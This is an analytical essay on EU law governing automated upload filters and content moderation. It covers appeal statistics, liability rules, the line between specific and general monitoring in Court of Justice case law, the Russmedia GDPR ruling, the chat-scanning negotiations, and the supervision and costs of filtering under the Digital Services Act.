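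The main source for the filters' own error rates is the reporting under Article 15. Until recently each company chose its own format. The European Commission announced in 2026 that platforms had started to use a common template, whose categories match those of the DSA Transparency Database, the public collection of platforms' reasons for their decisions. Platforms use the template to report accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language. The figures for each language could be used to test the complaint by Meta's employees about languages other than English. The decisions treated as correct may still be the company's own, in which case the error rate measures how often the software disagrees with the company's reviewers.

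### Copyright disputes on YouTube

The volume of automated copyright decisions is larger still. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that Content ID handles roughly 99% of all copyright claims on the site. It also reports that in 2024 uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual claims by rightholders. More than 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour. If 65% of disputes over automated claims did so, uploaders successfully challenged about 0.35% of those claims, or several million a year.

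Disputes resolved in the uploader's favour do not give the error rate of Content ID. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the rightholder does not answer a dispute within 30 days, and that YouTube counts this as a result for the uploader. Some of these claims may have been valid. But rightholders choose to earn money from over 90% of claimed videos instead of blocking them, and an uploader whose video stays online and earns very little has hardly any reason to contest even a bad claim. The higher dispute rate for manual claims does not prove that people are less accurate than software, since they may be handling harder cases.

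### Whether individual appeals are enough

All these procedures start only when somebody complains. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called reliance on them "procedural theatre". Few people appeal, and correcting one post at a time leaves the faulty rule or classifier in place. The people most harmed by errors may also be the least able to contest them. Naomi Appelman of the University of Amsterdam, writing for the DSA Observatory, points out that unjustified removals and blocks affect some people more than others, and that researchers repeatedly find that existing social marginalisation is reproduced online.

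Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, accepts that appeals cannot by themselves fix an unequal distribution of errors. But he argues that people rarely appealed in the past because they had no credible remedy apart from the courts, and that their behaviour can change once they have one. Civil society groups can bring disputes on users' behalf, and platforms can use the results to recalibrate their filters. In his view, if the law relied on regulators alone, users would depend on the authorities' priorities and could not correct the technology that governs their speech.

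The 165 million appeals suggest that many people will appeal if they can. There is less evidence that outside review makes platforms more careful. Husovec and the economist Lenka Fiala found in a laboratory game in 2018 and 2019 that providers decided more accurately when complainants could turn to an outside body. But Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that complainants in the game paid a fee, refunded only if they won, and that the body's decisions were binding. The eleven bodies now operating under Article 21 charge users nothing, and platforms may ignore their decisions. Sullivan and colleagues argue that free complaints encourage quantity over quality. They write from experience with a working group of platforms, which pay for these disputes, but their point about the experiment is fair.

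Individual cases can still reveal a pattern when counted together. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods, which is a good reason for a platform to re-examine how it applies those rules. Such a count misses mistakes that nobody contests, and finding them requires random checks like those described above.

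## When the law may require filtering, and who supervises it

Appeals and random checks deal with a filter's mistakes after they happen. Liability rules influence how many happen, because they determine which mistakes cost the platform money.

Sartor and Loreggia reject two simple rules. The first would make a platform pay for all unlawful harm that its users cause. Suppose a typical post earns the platform one cent, while a successful claim over an unlawful post costs it 1,000 euros. It would then be more profitable for the platform to remove any post with more than a one in 100,000 chance of being unlawful, even though almost all posts with so small a risk are lawful. Higher damages would lead it to remove even more posts.

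Under the second rule, only platforms that moderate are liable. A platform's safest policy would then be not to moderate, and abuse would spread. Courts in several European countries had moved in this direction by protecting only "passive" hosts and excluding services that organise, recommend or remove posts. The EU Court of Justice did not go as far in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), where it withdrew protection only if the operator's active role gave it knowledge of, or control over, the particular offers for sale. Sartor and Loreggia call the distinction between active and passive hosts misleading, because people need platforms to index posts and remove abuse.

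Sartor and Loreggia propose to make a platform's immunity depend on taking reasonable measures. Their model is an amendment to section 230 proposed by the American writers Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, which would protect only a provider that "takes reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its service" that clearly cause serious harm. They would add a Good Samaritan clause so that a platform could do more than the minimum without risking its immunity. To decide whether a measure is reasonable, a court would consider how much serious harm it prevents, how much lawful material it blocks, what it costs, how it affects the use of the platform, and the platform's size and business model. A site devoted to revenge pornography that takes no measures against it would be an easy case.

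The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Citron and Wittes limit the duty to serious harm, but Sartor and Loreggia refer only to unlawful harm to third parties when they list the advantages of such a rule. Most copyright infringements are unlawful but not serious in that sense, so dropping the limit could widen the duty a great deal. Second, a platform loses its immunity if it filters too little but faces only user complaints if it filters too much. As long as the exact minimum is unknown, a cautious platform will filter well beyond it, which is a milder version of the over-removal that the proposal is meant to prevent.

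### Limits on removing lawful posts

Sartor and Loreggia partly address this imbalance by questioning whether a platform should be free to remove anything it dislikes. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled both ways on private owners who refuse to carry speech. It ruled against Switzerland after a dominant broadcaster turned down an animal rights advertisement, but it did not give campaigners a right to protest in a privately owned shopping centre. Sartor and Loreggia conclude from these cases that a platform's freedom to remove a post should depend on how important the post is, how arbitrary the removal is and whether the user has an equivalent way to reach people. For example, they think Facebook or Google would be wrong to remove peaceful political speech, because these companies have something close to a monopoly.

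Sartor and Loreggia also doubt that terms of service settle what a platform may remove, because hardly anyone reads them and those who do have no alternative platform. A clause that allows a platform to remove any post for any reason may be unfair under EU consumer law. Article 14 of the DSA addresses the problem more directly by requiring platforms to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights.

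Sartor and Loreggia also suggest, less convincingly, that a platform should bear full editorial responsibility for everything it publishes if it selects posts "on policy grounds" rather than because they are objectionable or out of place. But a network that removes all political argument to keep the mood friendly could describe its reason either way. If a platform can lose its immunity because of how its reason is described, the Good Samaritan clause protects it much less than it appears to.

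### Six degrees of monitoring

EU law bans general monitoring obligations but allows specific ones, so whether lawmakers can require a filter depends largely on how broad an obligation can be and still count as specific. Sartor and Loreggia set out six possible duties, from the narrowest to the widest. The last column links them to the filtering methods described earlier.

| | What the provider must remove or block | How software could find it |
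|---|---|---|
| 1 | One copy of an unlawful file, identified by its address | No search needed |
| 2 | All copies of that file now on the service | Matching |
| 3 | Future copies as well | Matching of every new upload |
| 4 | Variations made from the file that keep its unlawful meaning | Fingerprinting, with some judgement of meaning |
| 5 | Similar and equally unlawful content made independently, such as the same insult in new words | Classification |
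| 6 | Everything in an unlawful category, such as incitement to hatred | Classification |

Sartor and Loreggia's sixth step groups the unauthorised copying of works listed in a given database with incitement and terrorism. Because the listed works are already identified, software finds copies by matching, as at the third step. The steps rank duties by how much material they cover, which is only loosely related to how hard that material is to recognise.

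According to Sartor and Loreggia, the EU Court asks whether the benefits of a particular monitoring duty outweigh the damage to other people's rights. The Court has never said at what point such a duty becomes general. Sartor and Loreggia's main evidence for this balancing test is *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). SABAM, a Belgian society that manages music rights, sought an order requiring the social network Netlog to filter out all the works in its repertoire. The Court weighed copyright against Netlog's freedom to conduct a business and its users' rights to data protection and to receive and share information. It found that the order would not strike a fair balance.

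That account merges two parts of the ruling. As Kornelius, in *Prior filtering obligations after Case C-401/19*, explains, the Court first found that the filter would require active observation of all users and all their information, which Article 15 of the eCommerce Directive forbids. It then assessed the order against fundamental rights as an additional matter. On this reading, the breadth of the search was enough to make the monitoring general, and the balancing supplied a second objection. (Sartor and Loreggia also cite *Promusicae*, from 2008, as a ruling against filtering a whole communication network. That case was about disclosing the identities of internet subscribers. The network filtering case is *Scarlet Extended*, from 2011.)

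*Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019) supports them better. A Facebook user had shared an article about the Austrian Greens and added a comment about the politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek that an Austrian court found defamatory. The EU Court accepted that a court could order Facebook to remove identical posts and also equivalent ones, provided that:

- the message remained essentially unchanged;
- the order specified the elements to look for; and
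- Facebook would not have to make an independent assessment of the content, so that it could rely on automated tools.

To find such posts, Facebook has to search everyone's posts. The Court nevertheless held that this was not general monitoring, and spoke of balancing the politician's reputation against the burden on the host. Kornelius notes that the Court did not mention its earlier rulings.

The Court seems too confident that software can identify equivalent posts. A newspaper report on the judgment that quotes the insult contains every element specified in the order, so software searching for those elements would remove it. To prevent that, a person would have to make the assessment that the Court wanted to spare Facebook.

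### Searching everything for one thing

Senftleben and Angelopoulos (2020), in *The Implementation of Article 17 CDSMD in EU Member States*, think much of this debate confuses monitoring specific content with monitoring *for* specific content. A guard who opens every visitor's bag to look for one stolen watch is still searching everyone. They argue that a monitoring duty is likewise general if a platform has to screen all its content, even when it is told exactly what to look for.

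Sartor and Loreggia want copyright filters to meet a requirement of "double specificity". A rightholder would have to name both the works and a limited group of likely infringers, and the platform would filter only that group's uploads. Without this limit, rightholders could each send long lists of works until the specific filtering duties added up to a general one.

They confine *Glawischnig-Piesczek* to defamation because nobody there holds a portfolio of thousands of protected items, which is a real difference from copyright. Their other reason, that defamation depends more on context than copyright does, is less convincing. If so, software will make more mistakes when it looks for defamation, which is a reason to be stricter there. Double specificity would also leave little of the duty to keep listed works off a platform, because a rightholder usually learns who the infringers are only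 after they have uploaded something. Angelopoulos and Senftleben (2021), in *An Endless Odyssey?*, extended their analysis to the proposed DSA.

The Court could have adopted their reading when it decided Poland's challenge to Article 17 of the Copyright Directive on 26 April 2022. It agreed with Poland that the article in effect requires platforms to review uploads in advance with automatic tools, and that this restricts an important means of sharing content online. But it upheld the article because of its safeguards. Platforms may not use a filter that fails to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and nobody can require them to block content if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful. The Court took this last limit from *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, so it did not confine that ruling to defamation.

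Kornelius concludes that platforms should block only what is clearly illegal. The Court did not fully accept either side's position on general monitoring. It allowed the screening of every upload, which Senftleben and Angelopoulos consider general monitoring, but it did not leave everything to case-by-case balancing. The most usable test is now whether the provider has to judge the content for itself. This test favours duties that software can carry out by matching, although a match alone cannot identify a parody.

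### The four conditions and better technology

Sartor and Loreggia concluded in 2020 that the law should require upload filters only for identified items and their detectable variations. Given the technology of the time, they ruled out requiring filters for an abstract category such as terrorist propaganda.

They also suggested a way to go further. EU law could treat a duty as specific if it concerned individually identified items, and prohibit anything wider unless four conditions were all met:

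1. The law identifies the unlawful items in clear, unambiguous language.
2. Automated tools can detect them accurately and at reasonable cost.
3. The providers concerned have access to these tools, given their resources and business models.
4. Using the tools for this purpose is acceptable on a balance of the interests at stake.

Sartor and Loreggia expected that better filters would lead courts to narrow the meaning of "general". Technology can help with the second and third conditions, and language models that apply a written policy have made some wider duties more realistic than they were in 2020. But technology cannot satisfy the first condition, because a definition of terrorist propaganda that two judges would apply differently is still ambiguous no matter how well a model follows it.

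Greater accuracy helps with only part of the fourth condition. A more accurate filter would remove fewer lawful posts, but it would still examine everyone's posts and might need more information about the people who wrote them to judge the context. For Senftleben and Angelopoulos, accuracy makes no difference, because even a perfect filter is general monitoring if it examines every post. The two readings therefore differ more in practice as filters improve.

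Test results can also overstate how well a compulsory filter would work, because people try to get around it. Sartor and Loreggia describe how researchers deceived a fingerprinting method similar to the music app Shazam's by altering the parts of a recording that the fingerprint relied on. Another way to attack a filter is to have one neural network produce messages and a second try to classify them. The messages that the second network gets wrong are then used against the real filter. A lawmaker applying the second condition would need to know how accurate a tool is against people trying to evade it, and would have to check again as they learned.

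### The rules the DSA adopted

On 20 October 2020, about a month after the study appeared, the Parliament adopted a resolution prepared by JURI on the coming DSA. It asked that the DSA not oblige platforms to use fully automated checks before publication, except where existing EU law provided for them. The study supported somewhat broader filtering requirements. Opposition to compulsory filters had been strong in the Parliament since the copyright dispute, so the partial agreement between the study and the resolution is poor evidence that Sartor and Loreggia influenced the text.

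Article 6 of the DSA keeps the old liability exemption for hosts and does not make it conditional on reasonable measures. The DSA imposes its duties of care separately, and a platform that neglects them risks a fine but does not automatically lose its exemption. This avoids one danger in the study's proposal, that a single dispute over a filter's quality could expose a platform to claims about all the content it failed to stop.

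Under Article 7, Europe's Good Samaritan clause, a provider does not lose its exemption from liability solely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content "in good faith and in a diligent manner". The clause is narrower than the one Sartor and Loreggia wanted, which would also have covered the removal of lawful but objectionable posts. It also does not protect a platform that finds illegal content and leaves it up.

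Article 8 of the DSA repeats the ban on general monitoring obligations. The article it replaced was addressed to member states, but Article 8 rules out any such obligation on providers, whoever imposes it. The EU can still depart from the ban in later legislation, subject to fundamental rights. Gosztonyi, Galewska and Školkay, in *Challenges of Monitoring Obligations in the European Union’s Digital Services Act*, find the DSA inconsistent with earlier European case law on this point and criticise the vague wording of the exceptions it leaves to member states. None of the four conditions became law, so judges still have to decide where specific monitoring ends and general monitoring begins.

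### Checking advertisements for sensitive data

The widest duty since then came from data protection law. In 2018 an unidentified person posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. Removal within an hour would normally count as expeditious under the eCommerce Directive.

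The Court nevertheless rejected the marketplace's defence in December 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the operator of such a marketplace is responsible under the GDPR for personal data in its users' advertisements. Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person it describes has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The operator cannot avoid these duties by relying on the eCommerce Directive.

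An operator can find these advertisements only by checking every advertisement for a category of content. The duty therefore belongs on the sixth step of the ladder, where Sartor and Loreggia thought compulsory filtering premature. They had predicted that courts would accept wider duties as filters became more accurate. The Court did accept a wider duty, but based it on the operator's responsibility for personal data rather than on progress in filtering. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU rules on online marketplaces liability for user content under the GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as a departure from long-standing case law on hosts.

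The judgment concerns marketplaces, and a court might treat a social network differently. If the same reasoning applied, a network would have to check every post that mentioned another person's illness or sexuality, and a filter that did this badly would block many people's posts about their own families.

### Searching messages for child abuse images

Under the four conditions, the case for a compulsory filter is strongest for known images of child sexual abuse, because the images are already identified, matching works well and the harm is grave. Yet the EU has argued over a regulation since May 2022, mainly because it would cover private messages as well as public posts. The Commission's original proposal included end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, but the Parliament and the member states both rejected that part.

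In most of the cases that Sartor and Loreggia discuss, a platform may filter voluntarily, and the dispute is about whether the law can require it to. Private messages are different because EU law protects their confidentiality, so a service needs an exemption even to scan them voluntarily. The last exemption expired in spring 2026. In July the Parliament voted for a more limited version, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Member states then adopted a temporary regime for voluntary detection, which runs until April 2028 and does not apply to end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

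The permanent rules remain in dispute. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, wants to delete compulsory detection orders and make voluntary scanning permanent. The Parliament wants to keep the orders but target them as narrowly as possible. It would also limit services' own searches to known items in the database of a planned EU Centre. The Council fears that services would find less abuse material than they do now if they could monitor only individual users.

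Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that by late November the Parliament's negotiators were insisting that searches target individual users, have a judge's approval and look only for known material. This is close to double specificity, because it limits both the items and the people. The study's test for compulsory filters limits only the items, which may be adequate for public posts but would allow a service to scan everybody's private messages. The Irish presidency of the Council hoped to finish the negotiations on 8 December 2026. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that on 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child abuse images, was still urging the Irish government to reach agreement "without delay".

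The copyright rules may change as well. Under Article 30 of the Copyright Directive, the Commission is to review the directive no earlier than 7 June 2026. The review could clarify how platforms should apply the limits the Court set in 2022.

### Supervisors and small firms

Since no statute can specify in advance which measures are reasonable, Sartor and Loreggia wanted public authorities to provide the detail, as data protection authorities do under the GDPR. National media or telecommunications regulators could order a platform to remove or restore content, and could specify the measures it needed for each kind of content. An existing European body or a new one would coordinate these regulators. Sartor and Loreggia pointed to banking, where the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks and works with national supervisors on the rest.

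The DSA's structure is similar. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the coordinators meet in a European Board for Digital Services, and the Commission supervises services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. But the coordinators mainly check whether platforms meet their duties and are not a general appeal authority for individual posts. This makes it harder for a government to use them to control what people say.

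Sartor and Loreggia's other practical concern was cost. Google had invested about $100 million in Content ID by 2018. Smaller platforms could buy matching from Audible Magic, at monthly prices from $1,000 for up to 1,000 videos to $28,000 for up to 10 million. A platform that used its full allowance would pay a dollar per video on the smallest of these plans and about a quarter of a cent on the largest. A uniform duty to filter would therefore favour the companies that already dominate the market. Sartor and Loreggia wanted the required measures to depend on a firm's size, its access to technology and the harm its users might suffer. They also wanted public money for open-source tools and data.

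The DSA also exempts small firms, but from different duties. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than 10 million euros in annual turnover or assets generally don't have to provide the complaint procedure, take part in out-of-court disputes or publish moderation reports. They must still give reasons when they remove a post. The exemption saves these firms money, but someone whose post is removed from a small platform may have no formal way to contest it.

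The GDPR duties in the Russmedia ruling are a more serious problem for small marketplaces. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether these duties are proportionate and feasible for such firms. Audible Magic's software recognises copies of known recordings, but a marketplace could not use it to check whether the woman in a photograph had agreed to the advertisement.
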